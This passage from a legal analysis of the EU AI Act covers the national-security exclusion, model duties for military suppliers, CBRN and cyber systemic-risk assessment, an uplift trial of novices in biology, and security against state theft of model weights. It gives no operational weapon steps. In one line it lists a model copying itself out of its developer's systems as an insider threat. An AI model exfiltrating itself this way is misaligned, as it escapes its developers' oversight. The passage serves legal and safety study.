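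The two exclusions treat private companies differently. The Court limited the GDPR's exclusion to state authorities, but it could not limit Article 2(3) in the same way without ignoring the words "regardless of the type of entity". It could still read Article 2(3) strictly by giving full effect to "exclusively" and "in so far" and by requiring the purpose to be genuine. Under that reading, a government that described a system for tracing benefit fraud as a national security tool would have to explain how the fraud threatened the state.

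### The critics' case

ECNL had already raised Vogiatzoglou's objection about drawing the line in advance while the Act was still a draft. It pointed out that developers do not build one system for investigating drug gangs and another for bomb threats. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. Pegasus was nominally for national security, but authorities allegedly also used it for law enforcement and abused it.

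The final text partly addresses this point. If a developer cannot limit a product to national security uses, the product has mixed purposes and the Act applies to it. The Pegasus example is still relevant, because a seller can describe a product as exclusively for national security and outsiders may take years to learn how its customers used it.

ECNL also feared that governments could revive banned systems by invoking national security. It proposed that the exclusion should not affect how EU law applies to activities it already covers. This would have put something like the rule in *La Quadrature du Net* into the Act, but the legislature did not adopt it. As a result, a system that Article 5 bars the police from using can be legal under the Act when an intelligence service uses it, and critics are right to call this a serious gap.

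Keeping order at a demonstration is a matter of public security, and on the Commission's reading, the Act always covers AI that police use for that purpose. To rely on the national security exclusion, a police force would need to show that it was dealing with something on the scale of a terrorist threat. Maggiore and colleagues therefore overstate the exclusion when they write that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance at climate protests. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom they interviewed, objected to the idea that whatever the Act exempts is allowed, because national constitutions protect fundamental rights too.

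The protection national law gives depends on the country. Constantino and van der Linden describe the Dutch intelligence services act of 2017, which requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They think this may come close to what the AI Act would have required. They are more worried about states with a record of questionable intelligence practices, where the exclusion leaves people with whatever safeguards the national parliament has chosen to provide. They also doubt that anyone will make sure a military system complies with the Act when a police force or prison starts to use it.

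Enforcement may be the larger problem. To challenge a claim of national security, a regulator has to know that the system exists and what it is for, and agencies keep both secret. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. Until the Court receives a case on Article 2(3), the Commission and the national authorities will decide how strictly to apply it, and Vogiatzoglou expects that the results could differ significantly between countries.

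## Does the exclusion apply to general-purpose AI models?

The exclusion probably does not cover a general-purpose AI model that a company sells on the EU market, even if some of its customers are armies. A model that a ministry trains for itself and never supplies to anyone is outside the Act, mainly because nobody has placed it on the market. The hardest case is when a company trains a model and sells it only to a defence ministry.

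### The argument from the wording

The second and third sentences of Article 2(3) exclude only "AI systems", but two other paragraphs of Article 2 also cover models. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models, including their output" if their sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market. The legislature named models in those paragraphs, so their absence from Article 2(3) looks deliberate.

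It could also have been an oversight, since much of the exclusion's wording is older than the chapter on models. But the negotiators were working on drafts of both in the same week in November 2023.

The term "AI systems" can hardly include models, because *Recital 97* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The recital also says that the rules on models apply even when a model is part of a system, and that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

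The way the Act assigns duties also supports this reading. The Act regulates the sale and use of AI systems, and either can have a military purpose. For models, only the provider has duties, and they begin when it places the model on the market. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on sale. The employer is not the model's provider and does not have to check compliance. An army that buys licences is in the same position, so it needs no exemption, and its purchase does not change the provider's duties.

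Even if "AI systems" included models, the word "exclusively" would keep a model with civilian customers under the Act. The dispute therefore matters mainly for models that only the military or the security services use.

### The argument from state powers

The argument for excluding models relies on the first sentence of Article 2(3), which is not limited to AI systems. Under that sentence, no part of the Act, including the chapter on general-purpose AI models, may affect the Member States' competences concerning national security.

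Under that chapter, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce risks, and recall the model from the market (European Commission, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The provider must also publish a summary of the model's training data. If an intelligence service had ordered a model trained on intercepted messages, these measures could expose the service's sources or deprive it of a tool it relies on.

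It would also be odd to exempt a weapon system but regulate the model inside it, because recital 24's reasons for the exclusion seem to apply to the model as much as to the rest of the weapon.

This result is fairly reasonable for a commercial model, because the European Commission supervises a product on general sale and the army remains free to decide how to use its weapon. Many military models are also not general-purpose. Under its guidelines, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation its training took. By the same reasoning, the Act's model duties do not apply to a model that only recognises tanks in aerial photographs.

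The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose model that only a ministry uses. There are no civilian customers to protect, and the Commission's supervision would mostly affect the state's own security work.

Still, the first sentence of Article 2(3) protects a state's power over national security and does not exempt every product the state buys, so anyone relying on it has to argue separately that each duty interferes with that power. Publishing a summary of classified training data would clearly interfere with national security, but it is much harder to see how a policy on respecting copyright would.

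### When is a model on the market?

Another argument for excluding a ministry's model, that it never reaches the market, seems wrong if a company licenses the model to the ministry, even as its only customer. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges, and there is no minimum number of customers. The European Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market.

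On a literal reading of Article 2(1)(a), a ministry or any other organisation that trains a model and does not supply it to anyone else has no duties under the Act's rules for models. The article covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, and putting into service includes the provider's own use. For models, it refers only to placing on the market.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) questions whether that reading holds for AI companies that use their most capable models internally. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo first suggests that "commercial activity" could include use in the provider's own business, as it does in another EU regulation, but doubts that this fits the natural meaning of placing something on the market.

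Pistillo finds an argument from recital 97 more persuasive. The recital says that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs an interface and other tools to do much useful work, so most internal use would count as placing the model on the market.

Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. An intelligence service that used its model to choose whom to watch would affect people's rights, so the exception would not apply. Read literally, the recital would therefore make the service a provider with duties to the Commission.

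That result is probably wrong. The recital says that the model duties apply "in addition to those for AI systems". This wording assumes that the Act covers the system, but the Act does not cover a system that serves only national security. Article 3(10) also requires a commercial activity, and a recital cannot remove that condition. Unlike an intelligence service, a company that uses a model to develop its products is at least in business, so Pistillo's argument works better for AI companies than for ministries.

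The research exclusions offer limited help to a defence ministry. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, using as a guide EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research and distinguishes them from product development. An experimental model that never left a military laboratory might qualify, but one that officers used every day to draft reports would not. Article 2(8) protects development work only until the model reaches the market or goes into service.

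### One model in five situations

Suppose a French company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold for systemic risk. The table shows who would have duties for each way the model, or one like it, might reach the military.

| Situation | The company's duties | The contractor's or ministry's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the model to the public | All those in Articles 53 and 55 | Not involved |
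| A contractor builds the model into a planning tool used only by the army | Unchanged | None |
| Someone tunes a version for a classified network | Unchanged, except where they would interfere with national security | None in most cases |
| Someone trains a separate model only for the ministry | None if the model is the ministry's own; otherwise probably those that do not interfere with national security | None |
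| The company publishes the model's weights and the army downloads them | All those in Articles 53 and 55 | None |

All the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to the commercial model. The company also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts.

The army's contractor has no duties under the Act for the planning tool, because the tool is an AI system with an exclusively military purpose. The contractor is not the model's provider either, because the company had already placed the model on the market. The company probably has to give the contractor technical information about the model. Article 53 requires it to do so for any business that provides an AI system built on the model, and sharing the information does not hinder the army.

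If the company tunes the model itself for use on classified networks, the European Commission regards the result as the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and includes everything the provider later does to it. The company's risk assessment should therefore cover the classified version too. If the original model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply, even for a version it tunes in 2026.

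If the ministry tunes the model itself, the Commission would normally consider it a new provider only if the tuning used more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold is 10^25 operations here, far more than most tuning needs. Even then, the ministry would meet the Act's definition of a provider only if it placed the tuned model on the market.

In France, for example, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement on 8 January 2026 with Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* describes a three-year deal under the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD. Marchandon reported for Reuters that Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models.

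If Mistral fine-tunes models it already sells in the EU, the military versions are part of the same models under the Commission's approach, and Mistral remains their provider. The agreement also covers the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Both also do civilian work, and an AI system they use for that work could fall under the Act. Mistral's duties for the model would be the same whether or not the system did.

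The relationship has since gone beyond supplying existing products. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and embedded systems, and work to industrialise key products for French defence. Article 2(6) might exclude an experimental model produced by the research, but it would not exclude the products, because their purpose is no longer only research.

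In June 2025, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Gov for US national security agencies. A version supplied only in the United States is not on the EU market, but if it comes from the same training run as a Claude model sold in Europe, the Commission's broad concept of a model could include it. The first sentence of Article 2(3) would not help Anthropic, because it protects the powers of Member States, not those of the United States. Including the version would probably have little practical effect, since Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, and a version confined to American classified networks may pose few of those.

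A government may also want a version of a model with fewer safeguards. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a European ministry made a similar request, the developer would still have to assess any resulting systemic risk. The developer could reasonably argue that a version on an isolated network needs different safeguards from one open to the public. The state could go further and claim that the Commission may not decide what a model used by the state's armed forces refuses to do. The first sentence of Article 2(3) gives that claim some support.

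Whether anyone has model duties for a model trained only for a ministry depends on whose model it is. If the ministry trains the model, or has a contractor train it on the ministry's behalf, and then only uses it, nobody has placed it on the market or has model duties. If a company trains a model as its own product and licenses it only to the ministry, that looks like a commercial supply. According to the European Commission, deciding under whose authority a model was trained requires a case-by-case assessment, which can include the contracts.

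In the second case, the wording of the Act supports applying the model duties, but the argument from state powers is strongest here. The company could also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, because a model on one closed network has little effect on the market and cannot spread "at scale across the value chain". The Commission might not accept this, because it does not let a provider avoid the systemic-risk class by citing its safety measures, and it could treat the closed network as one such measure.

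Most likely, the company would remain a provider but the Commission could not enforce duties that would reveal or obstruct the ministry's security work. If the company later sold the model to civilian customers, that reason for not enforcing those duties would no longer apply to the whole model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A company that publishes them free of charge can still be placing the model on the market. The open-source exemption does not apply here, because the company's model is in the systemic-risk class. An army that downloads the weights is only a user, and tuning them for its own use does not make it a provider.

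A developer that forbids all military use of a smaller model might lose the open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts licence terms that restrict dangerous uses, but only if they are proportionate and do not unfairly target categories of users. A ban on every military use might not meet these conditions.

If a foreign developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a European contractor supplies a system there that contains the model, the European Commission considers the contractor to be the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines make no exception for a contractor whose only customer is an army. Taken literally, they would exempt the contractor's weapon system but make the contractor responsible for a model that it did not train and may know little about. The model would have reached the EU market only as part of an excluded system, so there is a good case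 for excluding it too.

### What the official guidance says

None of the 144 paragraphs in the Commission's guidelines on models mentions Article 2(3), defence or national security. The Commission's answers to common questions describe the research exemption as covering work on "an AI system or model", but mention only AI systems for the military exemption. This difference fits the literal reading, though the Commission may just have been following the Act's wording.

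The most direct statement on this question is in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, from the vendor Modulos. It treats generative AI used exclusively for national security as outside the Act, but adds that the Act's chapter on general-purpose models still applies to the model's provider. This reading is sensible for commercial models but has no official authority.

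The 2026 legislation has not settled the question either. The Digital Omnibus left Article 2(3) unchanged. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU agrees to accelerate defence industrial base ramp-up and simplify defence procurement* describes the main measures of the Defence Readiness Omnibus as faster permits for defence projects and simpler procurement.

The Commission alone enforces the duties on models, so its view will matter most until a case reaches the Court. Its guidelines are not binding, but it has said it will base enforcement on them and revise them as it gains experience. A company that sells models to both civilian and military customers would take a considerable risk by relying on the exclusion.

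## Are AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks covered as systemic risks?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and large cyberattacks are systemic risks under the AI Act, even though governments treat both as matters of national security. Recital 110 names them, and the Code requires every signatory to assess them. This duty applies to the company that sells a model and does not regulate the state's own defence. Conventional weapons are less clearly covered, because the Code mentions them at most in a vague phrase.

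### How weapons entered a market law

The Act's chapter on models never mentions weapons. The link is recital 110, which illustrates systemic risk with examples. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, three of them concern attacks:

- CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing, acquiring or using weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as helping an attacker find and exploit flaws in software;
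- a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure.

"Barriers to entry" are the knowledge, skill and time needed to make such weapons, which most people lack. A provider therefore has to ask how much its model adds to what an attacker could already do.

The recital attributes these examples to "international approaches". Its wording closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments adopted in October 2023, including the unusual phrase "design acquisition". The G7 text refers to lower barriers "including for non-state actors". The recital omits those words, and nothing in it suggests that the attacker must be a terrorist or criminal rather than a state.

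The EU had used internal market law to regulate weapons before the AI Act. The Firearms Directive harmonises the rules on civilian guns, and Regulation 2019/1148 restricts the sale of chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Both rest on Article 114 TFEU, as the AI Act's chapter on models does. The directive does not apply to guns that the armed forces or the police acquire. The AI Act similarly places duties on those who sell a dangerous product and excludes military use.

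### What the Code requires

The Code, published as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers weapons in several places. Appendix 1.1 turns the five interests in Article 3(65) into five types of risk, including "risks to public security". It gives examples for the list as a whole, such as risks to critical infrastructure and economic security, but does not explain what belongs under each type. Signatories still have to look to the Treaties and the Court for the meaning of public security.

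Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, including "offensive cyber capabilities", CBRN capabilities and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". These are only a starting point for the analysis, because how dangerous a capability is also depends on factors such as who has access to the model, how easily users can remove its safeguards, and how many people would want to misuse it.

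The most important part for weapons is Appendix 1.4, which lists four risks that every signatory must assess, regardless of which risks it identifies itself: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks. In both the CBRN and cyber categories, a model can create the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or by significantly increasing the damage they can do.

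The cyber category covers only "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", so it would include helping a small group break into many power companies but not helping someone guess a classmate's password.

The requirements are stricter for the four listed risks than for others. For each of the four, the signatory must define tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one above the level the model has reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In all cases, it must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market.

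Each provider decides what level of risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that providers must set their criteria in advance, because this prevents them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. It also criticises how little providers have to publish, since even summaries of their risk reports are required only under limited conditions.

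Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported it. Even a provider that does not sign would find it very hard to argue that CBRN weapons and major cyberattacks are not systemic risks, because of recital 110.

### Is this national security policy by another route?

A government could object that the AI Act gives the Commission part of the responsibility for national security, which Article 4(2) TEU leaves to member states. To decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much for an AI model to give, someone has to judge who might attack, how skilled they are and how much harm a country could bear. States use secret intelligence to make such judgments. Under the Act, the model's provider makes them first, and the Commission can fine the provider for getting them wrong.

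The reply is that the duty concerns a product, since the provider must test its model and reduce the dangers that come from selling it. The state can still run its intelligence services, arrest suspects and prepare for an attack as it thinks best. On the Court's reasoning, the general risk of misuse that a provider assesses before release is also closer to public security than to national security.

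The Court upheld a comparable law in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019). The EU had tightened the Firearms Directive after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. The Czech government argued that the real aim was to fight crime and terrorism, which Article 114 does not empower the EU to do. The Court reasoned that differing national rules on the safety of goods can obstruct trade, and that rules for a market in guns have to deal with public safety because guns endanger the public as well as their owners.

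The judgment does not allow the EU to justify every security measure as a market rule. In 2000, the Court annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did nothing to help the internal market. The Act's rules on AI models are easier to defend, because a company usually sells the same model throughout the EU and without common rules could face 27 different sets of tests for weapons risks. Governments had until 2024 to challenge the Act directly, but a provider contesting a fine could still argue that the Act is invalid.

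The objection is more persuasive when a state wants to be stricter than the EU. Under *Campus Oil*, a state cannot rely on public security to restrict trade if EU legislation already protects that interest. If a government thought a model's safeguards against biological misuse were too weak but the Commission thought them adequate, the government might be unable to impose its own tests. In that case, the Act would have reduced the government's control over a danger to its population.

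Article 114(4) of the Treaty lets a state keep stricter rules on public security grounds, but only if they existed before the EU measure. The first sentence of Article 2(3) of the Act is probably more useful to states because it protects their powers over national security from the whole Act. A government with evidence that a terrorist group was using a particular model could rely on it to take urgent action. The Court could still review whether the threat was genuine and the measure proportionate.

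Under the Code, a signatory must describe whether and how government input influences its decision to go ahead with a model. It can also use "proxy evaluations for classified materials", tests that stand in for secret information, so that it can assess some weapons risks without the state having to share secrets.

### Conventional weapons and targeting

Guns, ordinary explosives, missiles and armed drones are not among the four mandatory risks. The Code's only specific reference that might include them is "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". The word "such" suggests weapons comparable to CBRN weapons, but it could also mean any weapon a model helps someone obtain.

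A provider could still identify conventional weapons as a risk to public security in its own search for systemic risks. CSET's summary of that search leaves out public security and mentions only public health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the definition, the risk would also have to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The risk from a model that repeats instructions from an old manual would not meet that condition, but the risk from one that lets a small group design and build large numbers of effective weapons might.

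Targeting, meaning the choice of what or whom to attack, is even further from the Code's list, because the phrase in Appendix 1.3.1 is about getting and spreading weapons. The mandatory CBRN risk includes the use of weapons, so it would cover help with choosing a target for a chemical attack. The Code has no equivalent for conventional weapons, although it does list the ability to control physical systems as a source of risk.

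The exclusion usually covers an army's targeting system, and the developer of the model inside it could reasonably decide that targeting is not a systemic risk under the Act. The Act therefore leaves a gap for some of the military uses of AI that people worry about most. The legislature apparently intended much of this gap, since it expressed a preference in recital 24 for regulating military AI through international law.

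Companies can choose to assess a wider range of risks. One of Anthropic's own risk categories covers models that could greatly speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models gives weapons development as an example, without limiting it to CBRN weapons.

### What export controls cover instead

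The EU's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including those that could help make weapons of mass destruction. The European Commission (2025) explains that companies need authorisation to export listed items from the EU, move them through it in transit, or broker their delivery to another country. *Werner* and *Leifer* concerned this kind of control.

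The list follows international agreements. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) names the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group among them, and notes that the Commission usually updates the list at least once a year. Global Sanctions names nuclear items, pathogens and toxins, chemicals, advanced semiconductors, computers and cryptography among the main categories. Items designed for military use are on separate lists.

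None of those categories is specifically for AI models. A model's weights are digital files, and the regulation treats sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically as an export. But controlled technology generally means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The weights of a general-purpose model do not fit that description well, so the list probably does not cover them. The list also generally exempts software and technology that anyone may freely obtain and pass on, which would help a developer that publishes its weights.

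The regulation can still apply to unlisted items. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter that knows an item is intended for such use must notify the authorities. Article 9 also allows a Member State to control unlisted items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. These powers could cover model weights, but they are designed for exports to particular buyers and destinations, so they are poorly suited to a service with millions of users.

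| Situation | AI Act's duties on models | Export and materials rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in Lyon asks a leading commercial model for help with a biological weapon | The provider must have assessed and reduced this risk | The Dual-Use Regulation does not apply, because nothing leaves the EU |
| A European firm sells listed laboratory equipment to a buyer in Asia | None | The firm needs an export authorisation |
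| A European developer sends weights to a foreign buyer that the authorities link to a weapons programme | Unchanged if the model is also on the EU market | The developer needs a licence once the authorities inform it of the risk |
| A shop sells a restricted explosives ingredient to the public | None | Regulation 2019/1148 bans the sale unless the buyer has a licence, where national law allows one |

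The older rules control access to materials, equipment and specific information, while the AI Act covers the general help a model can give, including to someone who never crosses a border. The two sets of rules complement each other because an attacker usually needs both know-how and materials.

### Anthropic's two biological-weapon thresholds

Anthropic's recent models show how a provider can carry out the duty. The company uses what it calls a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Code and a Californian law. It defines two levels of chemical and biological capability:

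- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare human experts whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

The levels roughly match the Code's two concerns, which are lower barriers for attackers and greater potential damage. The levels cover only chemical and biological weapons, so a signatory also needs criteria for radiological and nuclear ones.

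On 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that it was treating Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It based the decision on expert judgment as well as automated tests. Specialists used a version without the normal safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median of 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

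In another exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests the model can make up for much of a lack of expertise. But Anthropic also found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would notice, and concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists.

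Anthropic released the model even though it had reached CB-1. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use, and limited Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, to vetted users. The company considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, came to the same conclusion on both thresholds.

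The next model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but quoted test results that show how quickly the models are improving. Graders estimated that experts without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Still, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

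Mowshowitz doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance, and asks what result would have put the model over the threshold. That question also matters legally, because the Code requires tiers to be measurable. "Replacing a rare expert" describes the danger sensibly, but people can disagree about when a model has done so. Anthropic had called the decision on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also changed the threshold for new weapons during 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A provider may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but the Commission should ask whether the new one is easier to stay below.

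Safeguards can also block legitimate research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept them for sensitive fields such as virology. The Code encourages this kind of precision and gives the example of reducing biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical research.

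Cyber capabilities raise the same problem. All users can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers need to do to repair their own software. The Code nevertheless cites automated vulnerability discovery as an example of what can increase the danger of cyberattacks. For other cyber work, Anthropic chose stricter filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

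### A trial with 153 novices

Expert ratings and written tests do not show whether a beginner can do the practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

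Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

The models made no significant difference to the main result, how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

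There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

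The models in the trial are also now old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests can exaggerate how much a model helps beginners, and it is a reason not to assume that mid-2025 models had turned novices into capable virologists.

A trial of novices would not excuse a provider from testing a model released in late 2026. The Code requires up-to-date evaluations and a safety margin, and even a small increase in an attacker's chance of success can matter if the attack could kill a great many people. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns teams that already have money and trained scientists.

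## What must AI companies do about threats from states?

An AI company must assess how states could misuse its model, because the duty to manage systemic risks applies whoever the attacker is. Its duty to stop a state from stealing the model is less certain, because the Code describes only non-state attackers and insiders. When a Member State misuses a model, the exclusion may put the state's conduct outside the Act, but the company that sells the model must still assess the risk.

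### A foreign state that steals a model

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's supervision. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than a cent for about 750 words. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model.

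Commitment 6 of the European Commission's Code explains how to meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. A company that signs the Code must reduce the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release to an acceptable level. The commitment lasts until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

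A hostile state can obtain a model's weights without stealing them if the company publishes them. A company that plans to publish its weights therefore has to consider hostile states earlier, when it decides whether the risks of release are acceptable.

Each signatory must write a Security Goal naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code defines non-state external threats as operations comparable to an attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. These attackers have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

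Insider threats include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. The definition depends on the attacker's access rather than their employer, so it covers a foreign intelligence officer who gets a job on the company's research team. Every signatory must therefore guard against at least one kind of state attack.

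The Code does not define "other expected threat actors", but the phrase probably covers states, because the Code has already covered insiders and non-state outsiders. That leaves little for "other" to mean except states and unusually powerful criminal groups. The company's security goal must also take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, since foreign governments will want a model more as it becomes more capable.

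A company could object that the drafters described non-state attackers in detail, including their budget, but never mentioned states. It could also claim that it does not expect a state to attack it. The Commission might accept that claim from a small developer, but is unlikely to accept it from a company that has publicly accused Chinese and Russian state hackers of abusing its products.

### How much security is enough?

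Even if a Security Goal must include states, the Code does not specify how strong a state attack the company must withstand. An earlier draft was more specific and relied on RAND's five security levels, each matched to a category of attacker. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes Security Level 1 (SL1) as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as protection for a company that is a state's priority target.

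The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent against "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries". It also committed signatories to higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, under conditions set out in the detailed measures. The final Code doesn't require a particular level. A signatory must explain to the AI Office how far its security follows international standards or other guidance, of which RAND's report is only an example.

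The final Code therefore requires a lower level of security, but it could cover state attackers because "other expected threat actors" replaced a phrase limited to non-state adversaries. The third draft also expressly protected "associated assets", such as training code and insights into better algorithms, whereas the final Code's detailed measures mostly protect the model weights. A state that learned enough from algorithmic insights to train a comparable model would not need to steal the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, these insights are harder to guard, since an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

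The attackers considered at SL5 are far more capable than those at SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation, with a state's infrastructure behind them. That is a hundred times as many people and nearly a thousand times as much money as in the Code's definition of non-state threats.

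The draft standard would isolate the networks used for training and internal work from all outside networks, and keep each set of systems with direct access to the weights in a single building. The Code's list of security measures, by comparison, includes encryption, background checks, restricted access to data centres and frequent simulated attacks. A company could adopt all of these measures and still be an easy target for a determined state.

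RAND interviewed 32 experts and examined 38 methods of stealing model weights to estimate what different attackers can do. Eight of the methods were probably beyond the three weaker categories of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The estimates are uncertain because the experts disagreed much more about the strongest attackers than about the rest. RAND warned that the estimates may also be too low, because most advanced state operations never become public.

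Companies' own promises have tended not to cover the most serious state attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's framework as it stood in late 2025. The framework's security standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but it covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It did not cover a state that planned an operation specifically against Anthropic, although the company expected to need stronger protection against states later.

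The FAR.AI speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check this guess.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million distillation exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Anthropic blames Chinese AI developers for these campaigns, not the Chinese state. It is doubtful whether Commitment 6 covers distillation, because the Code does not define "model theft" and its detailed measures concern access to the weights.

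### A foreign state that attacks with a model

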